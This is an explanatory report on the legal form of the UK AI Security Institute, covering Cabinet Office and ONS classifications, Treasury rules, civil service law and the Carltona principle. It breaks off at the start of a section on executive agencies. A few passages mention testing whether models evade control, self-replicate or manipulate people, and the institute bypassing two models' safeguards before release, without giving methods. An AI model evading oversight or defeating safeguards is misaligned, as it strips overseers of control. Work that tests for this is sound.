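# UK public body classifications and the legal form of the AI Security Institute

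## The AI Security Institute and the legal terms needed to discuss its form

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a team of scientists and officials inside the British government that tests advanced artificial intelligence models and studies the risks they pose. It belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. No Act of Parliament created it, and companies provide their models for testing by agreement. There is now political debate about whether to put this arrangement on a "statutory footing". The decision depends partly on what kind of public organisation the institute is now and what kind it could become, because each legal form has different rules about who directs the institute, who employs its staff, where its money comes from and who answers for it in court.

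AISI's researchers examine models before and after release. They test how much a model helps someone planning a cyber attack, whether its safeguards hold against people who try to get round them, and whether it can copy itself, manipulate people or evade control. According to the institute, they also look for remedies, and it is putting more than £15 million of grants into research elsewhere. It gives away much of its testing software. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other countries' safety institutes now use AISI's main tool, Inspect.

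The AI Security Institute's work includes a recent comparison of the cyber skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

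Some of the institute's advice goes directly to the prime minister. In late November 2026, its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though the directors said they were highly uncertain. The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a committee of MPs, one of whom published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

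### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023. That June, ministers named the technology investor Ian Hogarth as its chair. They gave it £100 million and modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. It was to have the same "agility and delegated authority", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Ministers told the UK Parliament that it became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023, a change meant to reflect its work on risks from the most advanced systems.

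Two months later, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers said it would evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. It took over only the taskforce's research and evaluation. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, stayed in DSIT as ordinary policy work. Ministers promised to maintain the taskforce's annual funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money, but Parliament passed no law to back that promise.

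The present name dates from 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, announced it at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explained the new name by saying that the institute would concentrate on the use of AI for weapons, cyber attacks and crime, would run a new criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The 2023 paper had listed biased outputs among the institute's early priorities for testing, so on paper at least Kyle dropped a subject, although he said that the institute's work would not change, and he did not need a vote in Parliament to drop it.

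On 22 July 2026 Burnham broke up DSIT and divided its functions among other departments. The Cabinet Office took over responsibility for the AI Security Institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector, under its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). GOV.UK, the government's main website, lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office, but some of the institute's web pages still refer to DSIT. Its separate site described it as "a directorate" of DSIT in October, and DSIT's name was still in the footer of the page announcing de Zoete and Burnikell's letter on 30 November. The references to DSIT are out of date, but "directorate" is still accurate. It means a unit inside a ministerial department with no legal existence of its own, and the institute's legal form did not change when it moved to the Cabinet Office.

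Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur who advised the government on AI and helped set up the institute, became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ. Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, is a career civil servant who ran safety work in the original taskforce, according to his official biography, the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. Hogarth was still chair in June 2026. Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until September and is now vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). No statute defines what the chair and vice-chair may decide, although their titles sound like those of board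 members at a company or public corporation.

### Access by agreement

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The AI minister told Parliament in October 2025 that it tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with their developers. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025) put the number tested by then at more than 30. The journalist Paul Sandle reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give AISI access to models before release under voluntary agreements.

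The institute is also not a regulator, meaning a body that enforces rules on an industry. Ministers ruled that out in the 2023 paper, where they also wrote that it would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* includes a House of Lords exchange on this point from June 2026. A peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, and that Anthropic had launched them anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models beforehand. The institute had no power to delay the launch, even if the peer's account was entirely correct.

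AISI can also lose access to models for reasons that neither it nor the companies control. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. On 12 October ministers confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest models, after work with developers and the US government. A British statute might have given AISI a legal claim to those models during the gap, but it is unclear whether an American company would have obeyed the statute over the White House's request.

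### The Crown, departments and public money

In discussions of public bodies, "the Crown" means the legal entity to which ministers, government departments and civil servants all belong, not the King as a person. An AISI researcher on a civil service contract worked for the Crown under DSIT in June 2026 and still does today under the Cabinet Office.

A ministerial department is a part of the Crown that a minister heads and answers for in Parliament. The Cabinet Office is one, and Narayan (2026), writing as a minister there, replied when a committee of MPs asked about AI regulation in September 2026. A Prime Minister can usually create, merge or abolish departments without a new Act, which is why DSIT could disappear so quickly.

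Legal personality is the capacity to own property, make contracts, employ staff, and sue or be sued in one's own name. The Environment Agency has it because the Environment Act 1995 made the agency a corporation. AISI does not have legal personality, so if an unreleased model leaked from the institute's computers, the model's developer would have to bring any claim against the government.

Organisations that work at some distance from ministers generally have a sponsor department, which funds and oversees them and answers for them in Parliament. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs sponsors the Environment Agency, so the department's ministers answer questions in the Commons when flood defences fail. AISI has no sponsor department because it is part of a department itself.

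A department asks Parliament to approve its spending for the year in a request called an Estimate. AISI's costs fall within its department's Estimate, so MPs approve totals for the whole department, not a separate sum for the institute.

An accounting officer is the official who answers personally to Parliament for how an organisation spends public money. In a department this is normally the permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. If the Commons Public Accounts Committee wanted to know whether AISI had overpaid for computing, the Cabinet Office's accounting officer would have to answer, not de Zoete. An accounting officer who thinks a minister's plan is improper or poor value can refuse to proceed without a written instruction, which then goes to the public auditor.

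### What "statutory footing" can mean

In August 2026 Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported this in the context of putting the testing of models on a "statutory footing". People also use that phrase about the institute itself, which is a different proposal, and it is easy to argue for one while thinking of the other. The phrase covers at least three questions.

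One question is whether anybody has the legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release. That power need not belong to AISI. The peer in the Lords wanted AISI to have such powers, while the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wanted a dedicated regulator to have them, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

Another question is whether the institute itself is established in law. At present ministers can rename, move or close it, and they have already renamed and moved it. If an Act had established it, they would ordinarily need Parliament's approval to abolish it. An organisation with a basis in statute does not necessarily have legal personality, because Parliament can provide for it in an Act and leave it inside a department. For example, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch has its basis in the Railways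 and Transport Safety Act 2003 but is still part of the Department for Transport.

The last question is whether the law limits what ministers may tell the institute to do. Civil servants have a general legal duty to act with integrity and objectivity, but no statute specifically protects AISI's findings. On 30 November 2026 Burnham asked the institute to publish its letter to him and to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). In the same announcement he offered AI companies "independent evaluation" by AISI, which is usefully independent of the companies but not of him.

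A one-clause bill could change the answer to any one of these questions without changing the others. If the clause required developers to give the minister access to every advanced model a month before release, AISI's staff would use that power on the minister's behalf, but the institute would have no more legal existence than before and ministers could still direct it as they pleased. If the clause instead made AISI a corporation and let the minister give it binding orders, the institute would exist in law but would have no power to demand access to models and no protection from ministers. If the clause instead barred ministers from altering or suppressing the results of model tests that their officials carry out, it would limit ministerial direction, but AISI would still be a directorate and nobody would have gained a power over developers.

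### Four points of comparison

Parliament can give testing powers to almost any kind of organisation. If the organisation is not a legal person, Parliament does this by giving the powers to a minister. The choice of form has more effect on the organisation's existence and how it is directed than on whether it can have these powers. The forms are most usefully compared by ministerial control, staffing rules, budget and legal personality.

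Ministerial control covers who appoints the leaders, who sets priorities, who can overrule a decision and who decides what to publish. It also affects how the institute deals with Parliament. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its July request to meet the institute had not been confirmed until that week. Whatever caused the delay, the MPs were dealing with a minister's officials, and under long-standing government guidance, officials give evidence to committees on their minister's behalf.

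Staffing rules determine whether the people who test models are civil servants. If they are, the institute must normally recruit them on merit through fair and open competition, and has limited freedom over their pay. These constraints matter because the institute competes with AI companies for engineers.

Organisations' budgets differ mainly in how the money reaches them, and a different party can cut the budget under each route. The money can be part of a department's Estimate, as AISI's is, or the organisation can have its own Estimate. A sponsor department can also provide grant in aid, which is money for the general running of a body outside the department, or the organisation can earn money from customers.

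Legal personality matters for AISI because its work depends on agreements with developers about secret and valuable software. As a directorate, it cannot be a party to these agreements in its own right. A contract over an unreleased model has to be made on behalf of the Crown, and the obligations would remain with the government if ministers moved or closed the institute.

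## How the written rules sort public bodies

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the Cabinet Office both classify British public bodies. The ONS compiles the national accounts, the official record of the country's economy, and has to decide which organisations' spending and debts count as the government's. The Cabinet Office classifies bodies so that those with similar jobs follow similar rules on money, staff and oversight. It may add its own label only if the ONS has already placed the body in central government, according to *Public bodies*, the Cabinet Office's guidance page for departments.

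The ONS first asks whether the government controls an organisation's general policy. The Cabinet Office's *Classification Of Public Bodies* (2016), part 1 of its Public Bodies Handbook, lists the evidence of control: ministers' power to appoint the organisation's leaders or veto their appointment, funding terms that let ministers control its spending, or a general right for ministers to run it from day to day. If the government has control, the organisation belongs to the public sector, and the ONS then assigns it to central government, local government or public corporations. Public corporations earn more than half their income from sales in a market.

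The Cabinet Office classifies central government bodies as executive agencies, non-departmental public bodies (NDPBs) or non-ministerial departments. These are three of the five forms open to AISI. The other two are a directorate, which has no label because it is an ordinary part of its department, and a "public corporation", which is an ONS term.

| Form | Where the ONS counts it | Cabinet Office label |
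|---|---|---|
| Directorate | Central government, within its department | None |
| Executive agency | Central government | Executive agency |
| Non-ministerial department | Central government | Non-ministerial department |
| Executive NDPB | Central government | Non-departmental public body |
| Public corporation | Public corporations | Normally none |

The main exceptions are some older executive agencies, known as trading funds, which fund themselves from sales. The ONS counts them as public corporations even though they are legally part of departments. The Cabinet Office no longer lets executive agencies become trading funds.

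Ministers can choose to set up an executive agency, but the ONS decides which sector a body belongs to. Ministers can only design the body and wait for that decision. To avoid a long wait, a department fills in the ONS questionnaire and sends it to the Treasury's Classification Branch, which gives a provisional answer.

Neither classification determines a body's legal form. An NDPB can be a company, a charity or a corporation created by statute, and the Cabinet Office describes it as a misconception that "company" and "arm's-length body" are alternatives. If ministers turned AISI into a company, the ONS would still have to place it in a sector, and the Cabinet Office might classify it as an NDPB.

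### Whether to create a body at all

The guiding principle of part 1 is that a body's category should depend on how much freedom from ministers it needs to do its job. Departments apply this principle with two decision charts. They use chart 1 to decide whether the government needs a new public body and which part of the state should run it, and chart 2 to choose a category. The Cabinet Office wrote both charts for new functions, so they fit AISI imperfectly because it already exists.

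A department starts chart 1 by deciding whether the function is necessary and whether the state should provide it. Ministers clearly think AISI's work is necessary, since Burnham has offered AI companies evaluation by the institute. The need for the state to provide it is slightly easier to dispute, because developers and private firms also test models. But a government that relied entirely on their tests would be judging the risk of cyber attacks from tests it had not designed and might not be able to repeat.

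The department then considers whether there is enough demand for the function and whether it contributes to government policy, a commitment or a legal duty. If not, the department should wait. AISI easily passes this test because two successive governments have made it part of their AI policy.

To avoid duplication, the department should next check whether another organisation already provides something similar and, if so, attach the function to it. AISI already tests AI models for the government, so an official reading this literally could conclude that no new body is necessary. Supporters of a new body would reply that they want to move the work, not duplicate it, and that seems the better reading. The official could also suggest moving the cyber tests to the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, though it is a less obvious home for research on whether models manipulate people.

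A body that would cover more than half its costs from commercial activity should be a public corporation. AISI is funded through its department's Estimate and gives away much of its software, so it is far below that threshold today.

Finally, the department decides whether the function belongs to the government, Parliament, local councils or the devolved administrations of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Parliament is a serious alternative to the obvious choice, the government. It has its own public bodies, such as the National Audit Office (the public auditor), for work that needs even more independence from ministers than an arm's-length body has. An AI testing body that answered to Parliament could publish results that embarrassed the government, but it would find it harder to give a prime minister confidential advice or to run a team with the Home Office, as AISI does now.

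### Which category to choose

In chart 2, a department first decides whether to deliver the function internally. If it does, the unit gets no Cabinet Office label. Part 1 has no entry for directorates, but its description of an "office or taskforce" fits AISI closely. Civil servants staff such a unit, a minister can create it without legislation, and it may have a non-executive chair. The Cabinet Office adds that these units usually last less than three years. AISI has lasted longer if one counts from the taskforce of April 2023. This breaks no rule, because three years is only the usual duration, but ministers can hardly present AISI as a temporary project any more.

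If the function needs outside technical expertise and political impartiality, the department goes down the other branch and picks a degree of freedom:

- An executive agency takes its money directly from the department and stays close to the department's policy.
- An NDPB has some control over policy in its operations, and lives on grant in aid or a levy.
- A non-ministerial department has the most control over its policy and operations, and has its own Estimate.

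The most disputable step for AISI is whether to leave its department at all. The argument for staying is that its work feeds directly into national security decisions, which ministers have to make and defend. The argument for leaving is that a minister who has promised a safe and profitable AI industry has reasons to dislike a bad test result, and outsiders may trust the result less if that minister's staff produced it. The chart doesn't help in choosing between these arguments, because a department has to know how much freedom the function needs before it can use the chart.

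If AISI did leave, the wording of the guidance would favour an NDPB. Executive agencies are for carrying out a department's work "as distinct from giving policy advice", and AISI does both. The Treasury regards non-ministerial departments as rarely the right choice, because their accountability to Parliament is limited. It considers the NDPB's flexible structure suited to "specific and technical functions", which fairly describes testing AI models. But the guidance doesn't require an NDPB, and the Treasury leaves the final decision on form to ministers.

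Chart 2 also has two problems. It treats a body with its own Estimate as needing more independence than one funded by a grant. It also places executive agencies on the "external" branch, although an agency is legally part of its department. A department could therefore answer that a function must move outside the department and still end up keeping it.

Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the rulebook on public spending, the need for independence does not by itself determine a body's form. A department makes a body independent by specifying how it is to operate. This is hard to reconcile with the Cabinet Office's guiding principle, but it is more useful for AISI. A rule on publication would directly address the worry that a minister might suppress a test result, which could still happen in an NDPB if its framework document gave the minister approval over every publication.

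### The three tests

Part 2 of the handbook, the Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm’s-Length Bodies*, dates from 2018. Its starting point is that departments should create arm's-length bodies only as a last resort. A proposal must pass at least one of three tests:

1. The function is technical and needs external expertise.
2. People must be able to see that the body delivers the function with "absolute political impartiality".
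3. The body must act independently of ministers to establish facts or figures with integrity.

AISI's work is certainly technical, but whether it needs "external" expertise could be disputed. The institute has hired scientists and engineers from outside government as civil servants, so a sceptic could argue that it already has the expertise and didn't need a new body to get it. The best reply would be evidence from staffing records that civil service recruitment or pay is keeping out people the institute needs.

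AISI's case on impartiality is weaker than it looks, because choosing which risks to test is partly political and ministers have treated it that way. In February 2025, Kyle removed bias from the institute's agenda. Somebody who thinks elected politicians should make that choice would want AISI to fail the impartiality test. It is easier to argue that testers should be impartial in how they test a risk after ministers have chosen it.

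The test about facts suits AISI best. How often a model helps with a cyber attack and how long its safeguards last against a determined user are factual questions, and a false answer could do a lot of harm. Anyone relying on this test would still need to explain why testers must be independent of ministers when civil servants already have a legal duty to act with integrity. They might point to national statistics, which the public would be unlikely to trust if ministers could edit them.

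AISI needs to pass only one of the tests, and it probably would. Passing would make the proposal eligible for approval but would not guarantee it. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, proposed replacement tests in *When should public bodies exist* (2023), but the Cabinet Office has kept the originals.

### The business case, the approval and the site

A department that wants a new body must first look for other ways of doing the job. It should consider doing nothing, paying a private or voluntary organisation, using an existing body, setting up a temporary one for less than three years, and keeping the work in-house. For most proposals, doing nothing means that the work does not happen, but AISI would carry on as a functioning directorate. This makes a new body harder to justify, and the better AISI performs, the more reason ministers have to leave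 it as it is.

The comparison goes into a business case with five parts. The department explains why it needs a new body now, weighs the costs and benefits of the options, covers contracts and staff transfers, shows that it can afford the plan, and describes how it would manage the body. The business case must include the extra cost of a new body compared with running the function from the department or an existing body. For AISI, the extra cost might cover a board, a finance team and separate accounts. The benefit would be something like public trust in test results, which is much harder to value in money.

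The approval process has twelve steps. The team making the proposal checks the alternatives, the three tests and the likely classification. The department's own specialists in arm's-length bodies then grade the proposal red, amber or green. Red means that the proposed body is likely to be an arm's-length body and needs a full business case, while green means that the ONS is unlikely to count it as central government. Officials in the Cabinet Office and the Treasury examine the business case before the department's minister writes to Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, for formal approval.

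Nobody may announce the body until both have agreed, even if it would start work in "shadow" form before its official launch. Afterwards the department and the new body negotiate a framework document, which the Treasury must also agree. The department also publishes the business case, with any confidential parts removed.

AISI has been part of the Cabinet Office since July 2026, so under this process the same department would write the business case and judge it. Different officials would do each job, but the Chief Secretary would be the only minister from outside the department whose formal approval is required. That might make approval easier to get, or it might make the Treasury more suspicious.

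These rules bind departments but not Parliament. If MPs amended a bill to create an independent AI institute, the resulting Act would be valid even if no one had prepared a business case.

The Cabinet Office also expects new arm's-length bodies to have their offices outside London, meaning more than 60 miles from the Treasury's postcode. A body can apply for an exemption if it has an "unequivocal business need" to be in the capital, but a preference for London does not count. The rule does not affect AISI while it is a directorate, but it would apply as soon as ministers proposed to make it an agency or an NDPB. AISI could argue that it needs to be near ministers, AI companies' London offices and the engineers it wants to hire. Officials could reply that GCHQ does secret and highly technical work from Cheltenham. It is hard to predict whether AISI would get an exemption, and without one it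 could lose staff who did not want to move.

### When Parliament has to legislate

Parliament approves departments' Estimates every year in a Supply and Appropriation Act, but this is usually not enough to authorise a lasting new service. In the early 1930s, parliamentarians worried that the government was providing public services that Parliament had never explicitly backed. The Treasury responded by promising the Public Accounts Committee, in the Concordat of 1932, that departments would not spend money without adequate legal authority.

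The current version of the rule is in HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026), which revised the relevant chapter of *Managing Public Money* in April. Under this "new services rule", most significant new policies that ministers intend to last need their own Act before any money goes on delivering them. The exceptions are narrow:

- Routine spending under ministers' existing common-law or prerogative powers, for example on rent and salaries or on defence of the realm.
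- Temporary services that last no more than two years in total. A department cannot use this exception as a two-year head start on a permanent service.
- Modest spending of no more than £2.75 million a year.

The Treasury must agree explicitly before a department relies on the exceptions for temporary or modest spending. The Concordat is not a statute, so a department that broke it would not automatically be breaking the law. But the spending would be irregular, the auditors could qualify the department's accounts, and the Public Accounts Committee could make the accounting officer explain it in public.

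Even in its present form, AISI is neither temporary nor modest in the Treasury's sense, because it is more than two years old and its taskforce began with £100 million. Its spending must have another legal basis, such as ministers' common-law powers or an older Act that lets them pay for research. AISI has also moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office. According to *Managing Public Money*, a department that takes over a function from another may have to amend its "ambit", the description in its Estimate of what it may spend money on, or even bring in legislation to comply with the new services rule. Whether the Cabinet Office had to do either depends on which powers AISI used before the move.

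A new public body counts as a new service, and the Treasury requires the right legal powers to exist before a department sets one up. Whether this requires a new Act depends on the body's form. A department can establish an executive agency itself, because the agency is not a separate legal person and can use the department's powers. The Prime Minister usually establishes non-ministerial departments, although their powers generally come from legislation. An Act or equivalent sets out the structure and powers of most executive NDPBs. The Treasury no longer accepts royal charters as a way to create public bodies, because they bypass Parliament.

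The rules are less clear for companies. Ministers can register one under the Companies Act 2006 without going to Parliament, and governments have done so for decades. In *Public Expenditure*, Murray (2025), then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, admitted that it had been unclear how this practice fitted with the Concordat. The Treasury and the Public Accounts Committee exchanged letters about it in late 2024, and the Treasury then revised its guidance. A company that took over AISI's work would still be a new public body, so registering it would not remove the need for legal powers. Compulsory access to models would need an Act whatever legal form AISI took.

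Ministers can also borrow from the Contingencies Fund, a reserve the Treasury controls, while a bill is still going through Parliament. The bill must have passed its second reading in the Commons, the vote on its general principle, and must be virtually certain to become law without substantial changes. The spending must also be urgent and in the public interest, and political pressure is not enough to meet this test. AISI would struggle to show urgency, because it could go on testing models as a directorate until the bill passed.

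### The rules in late 2026

The handbook is old but still in force. In November 2026 the Cabinet Office's guidance page still directed departments to parts 1 and 2. In *Arms Length Bodies*, a reply to an MP on 31 March, Cabinet Office minister Turley (2026) confirmed that the approvals process had not changed since July 2024. After ministers approve a body, officials turn to part 2.1, the Cabinet Office's *Setting Up a New Arm’s-Length Body (ALB)*, which covers the period up to the first review, about 18 to 24 months after the body opens. *Managing Public Money* is the most recent of the documents; its 2026 edition replaced the 2025 one.

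Ministers' attitude to these rules did change. In April 2025 Pat McFadden, then the senior minister in the Cabinet Office, told departments to justify each of their "quangos", the informal name for arm's-length bodies. According to the Cabinet Office's *Hundreds of quangos to be examined for potential closure*, departments had to presume that each body would close, merge or hand its work back unless there was a compelling reason for it to be separate. Bodies that scrutinise the government or protect the rule of law were safe. Turley confirmed that ministers now judge proposals for new bodies by the same principles.

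AISI's prospects under the four principles are mixed. Ministers should oversee policy of national importance, which weakens the case for independence for a body that makes AI policy, though less so for one that only runs tests. Bodies should not duplicate departments' work, and a separate AISI might well develop a policy team whose work could overlap with that of the AI strategy officials it left behind in the Cabinet Office. The need to deal with outside interests does not justify a separate body, so AISI's relationships with developers would not help its case. The last principle would help, because it supports using an arm's-length body to give independent advice where there is a clear justification for it.

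Technical expertise is not one of the four. Under the 2018 tests, a function that needs outside experts is eligible for a new body for that reason alone. McFadden's department argued in 2025 that bringing work back into departments would retain the staff's expertise, which implies that experts can work well for a minister. AISI's easiest argument under the handbook is therefore much weaker, and the case for a new body now depends much more on whether test results need protection from ministers.

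The think tank Policy Exchange has proposed a test with a similar emphasis, which *The blob* (Evans, 2026) describes. The criteria would be whether the state needs to act at all, whether the function needs genuine independence from ministers, and whether an arm's-length body is the most efficient way to deliver it. Expertise is again not among the criteria.

Burnham's government has kept up the pressure on arm's-length bodies since it took office in July 2026. Its policy statement that month included plans to consider moving their work to local leaders or departments (Dunton, 2026, *Civil service ‘must become smaller and more strategic’, Burnham says*). In November Louise Haigh, effectively Burnham's deputy, complained to business leaders that politicians had "outsourced" accountability to unelected regulators and arm's-length bodies, and promised to examine what the government could devolve,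 dissolve or deliver through departments (speech transcript in Haigh, 2026, *CBI Keynote Speech*; also covered in McKeon and Montague, 2026, *Nature quango facing extinction*). Setting up an independent AISI would go against this approach.

Ministers do not always follow their own presumption, though. In February, Turley had told Parliament in another answer with the same title that they had announced ten new arm's-length bodies since July 2024 to carry out manifesto promises. By November, Evans counted at least 15 that the government had set up, including a football regulator. Ministers have also announced the closure of existing bodies, including Building Digital UK, and the Ministry of Defence told Parliament in April 2026 that it had turned two advisory NDPBs into expert committees inside the department.

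## Forms inside the Crown: directorate, executive agency and non-ministerial department

AISI could stay a directorate, or become an executive agency or a non-ministerial department, without leaving the Crown. Its staff would be civil servants in all three forms. The main difference is how closely ministers control the work. A minister runs a directorate directly and supervises an agency through its chief executive, but usually has no general right to give orders to a non-ministerial department that has its own Act.

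### Directorate

Parliament usually gives statutory powers to ministers, yet officials make most of the decisions. The Court of Appeal explained why this is lawful in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). An official had requisitioned a factory under wartime emergency regulations that gave the power to the Commissioners of Works. Carltona argued that a commissioner should have made the decision personally, but the court disagreed. Lord Greene said that ministers had too many functions to attend to each one, and that there had no doubt been thousands of requisitions. He said officials normally used ministers' powers under ministers' authority, because public business would otherwise stop. Lord Kerr quoted the passage in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020).

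Under this "Carltona principle", a decision that an official makes using a minister's power is legally the minister's own, not a delegate's. FTB's *Government Powers* (2020) cites a Supreme Court case on this point. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision, even if they never saw the file.

The principle covers some serious decisions. According to the UK Supreme Court, judges have accepted that officials could approve the equipment police use to breath-test drivers, ask a court to wind up a company, and notify people that the government intended to deport them. The breath-test case is the closest to AISI's work. An inaccurate device could lead to the arrest of a sober driver or leave a drunk driver on the road, but the home secretary still didn't have to examine it personally.

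Much of what AISI does needs no statutory power. HM Treasury describes ministers' powers to direct their departments as very broad, because ministers may generally do anything that legislation does not prohibit or limit. A minister can therefore tell AISI to start or stop testing a new kind of model without checking whether an Act covers it.

AISI's agreements with developers are the minister's agreements, even when an AISI official negotiates and signs them. AISI and the rest of the Cabinet Office are the same legal person, so a confidentiality clause against disclosure to "third parties" might not stop testers from sharing what they learn with colleagues who write AI policy or buy software for the civil service. A careful developer would name the teams that may see the model and specify what they may use it for.

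The department also decides how much of its Estimate AISI gets and, subject to Treasury rules, can move money between its teams during the year, which officials call virement. If AISI needed more computing power to test a dangerous model, the Cabinet Office could take the money from a project that was running late. It could also take money from AISI to rescue that project, and MPs would not have to vote on either decision.

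The Treasury limits this freedom. A department can't normally use money budgeted for investment, such as buying computers, to pay salaries. It also needs the Treasury's direct consent for spending that is novel, contentious or likely to have expensive repercussions elsewhere in the public sector, however small the sum. Unusually high pay for AI engineers might need this consent, since other departments' engineers could ask for the same.

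A unit like AISI does not produce its own accounts, according to the Cabinet Office. Its income and spending appear in its department's accounts. Outsiders who want to know what AISI spends on computing therefore depend on what ministers choose to publish or tell Parliament.

### Civil service rules

Part 1 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 sets the main rules on AISI's staff, which would still apply if it became an executive agency or a non-ministerial department. Departments must select civil servants on merit, after fair and open competition. Normally, AISI would advertise the post, and a panel would assess all candidates against the same criteria and choose the best. A minister who wanted a particular researcher to lead the cyber tests could encourage her to apply but could not appoint her directly. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, publishes recruitment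 principles and checks that departments follow them.

The Act has exceptions for special advisers, who are ministers' political appointees, and for some senior diplomats. The Commission can allow other exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. For example, a department can make some short-term appointments without a full competition, or borrow people from other employers. These routes help a team that needs scarce skills quickly, but they are a poor way to build a permanent staff.

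Nationality rules open most civil service jobs to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and to some Europeans. A department usually needs an exception to employ an American engineer.

The 2010 Act's rules on recruitment and conduct do not cover the intelligence agencies, including GCHQ. If ministers moved AISI's cyber tests to GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, the testers would still work for the Crown, but those rules would not apply to them.

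The Act also requires a Civil Service Code, which forms part of civil servants' terms of employment. The Code's four values are integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Testers must give ministers accurate evidence and not ignore inconvenient facts. They must also carry out ministers' lawful decisions and not disclose official information without permission.

The Code protects the accuracy of AISI's results much better than it protects their publication. Suppose AISI finds that a simple attack defeats a model's safeguards. If a minister told the testers to report that the safeguards had held, the minister would be asking them to break the Code. They could refuse and complain within the department, and then to the Commission, which can investigate and make recommendations. But a minister could probably tell them to keep an accurate report private for six months without breaking the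 rules, unless some other law required publication.

### An Act that gives testing powers to a minister

Parliament could make testing compulsory and leave AISI exactly as it is. The Act might work as follows:

1. Parliament gives a minister the power to send a notice to any company whose AI model passes a threshold of capability.
2. The notice requires the company to provide access to the model by a certain date, with enough technical help for a proper test.
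3. A company that refuses faces a fine but can appeal to a tribunal.
4. The minister may use what the testers learn only for purposes listed in the Act.

The Act would not need to mention AISI. Under the Carltona principle, AISI's officials could choose the models, write the notices and sign them on the minister's behalf.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is a precedent. It gave the Secretary of State powers to examine company takeovers, demand information and block deals that threaten national security, but did not create a new public body to use them. Civil servants in the Investment Security Unit handle the cases, and the unit moved from the business department to the Cabinet Office in 2023 with no change to its legal form.

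Parliament would need to give the power to the right minister. Many Acts refer to "the Secretary of State", a title that ministers in the Cabinet Office do not always hold. Under the Carltona principle, officials generally act for ministers in their own department, so if the Act gave the power to a minister elsewhere, AISI's staff might need separate authority to use it. If a later prime minister moved AISI again, the government might also have to transfer the power by order.

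The Act's wording could also displace the Carltona principle, as it did in the case of Gerry Adams, later leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain him without trial. The legislation allowed junior ministers to sign such orders, but only where it appeared "to the Secretary of State" that somebody was involved in terrorism. Nobody could show that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had considered the case himself. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court decided that Whitelaw had been required to consider it personally, and quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape.

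Lord Kerr wrote that judges should look at the structure of the legislation, its wording and the gravity of the consequences. He provisionally doubted that they should start by presuming that officials may act. Ministers think the court got the case wrong. In the UK Parliament's *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), they called the Carltona principle "vital" and proposed clauses to validate the old detention orders retrospectively. The clauses were not yet law in May 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). They concern detention in Northern Ireland and would not determine how judges read an AI Act.

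A court would probably let officials issue a notice that only required access for a test. An order to delay a launch could harm a developer far more, so the developer would have a better argument that the minister had to decide personally. But in the 1970s a judge allowed an official to start winding-up proceedings against a company, while accepting that this could seriously damage it. Drafters could avoid the dispute by listing the decisions that need the minister's own signature. Parliament did something similar in the Immigration Act 1971, which barred officials from using certain powers on the home secretary's behalf.

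The minister responsible for AISI can order, delay or stop its tests, and in practice de Zoete and his staff can make most of those decisions under the minister's authority. A developer can also prevent a test by refusing access. If Parliament gave the minister compulsory powers, developers could no longer do this, but the minister's control over AISI would not change.

### Executive agency

Ministers could give AISI more managerial freedom by turning it into an executive agency. Governments began creating agencies after a 1988 report recommended separating service delivery from departments that mainly made policy. The rules are in the Cabinet Office's *Executive Agencies*, part 3 of the Public Bodies Handbook.

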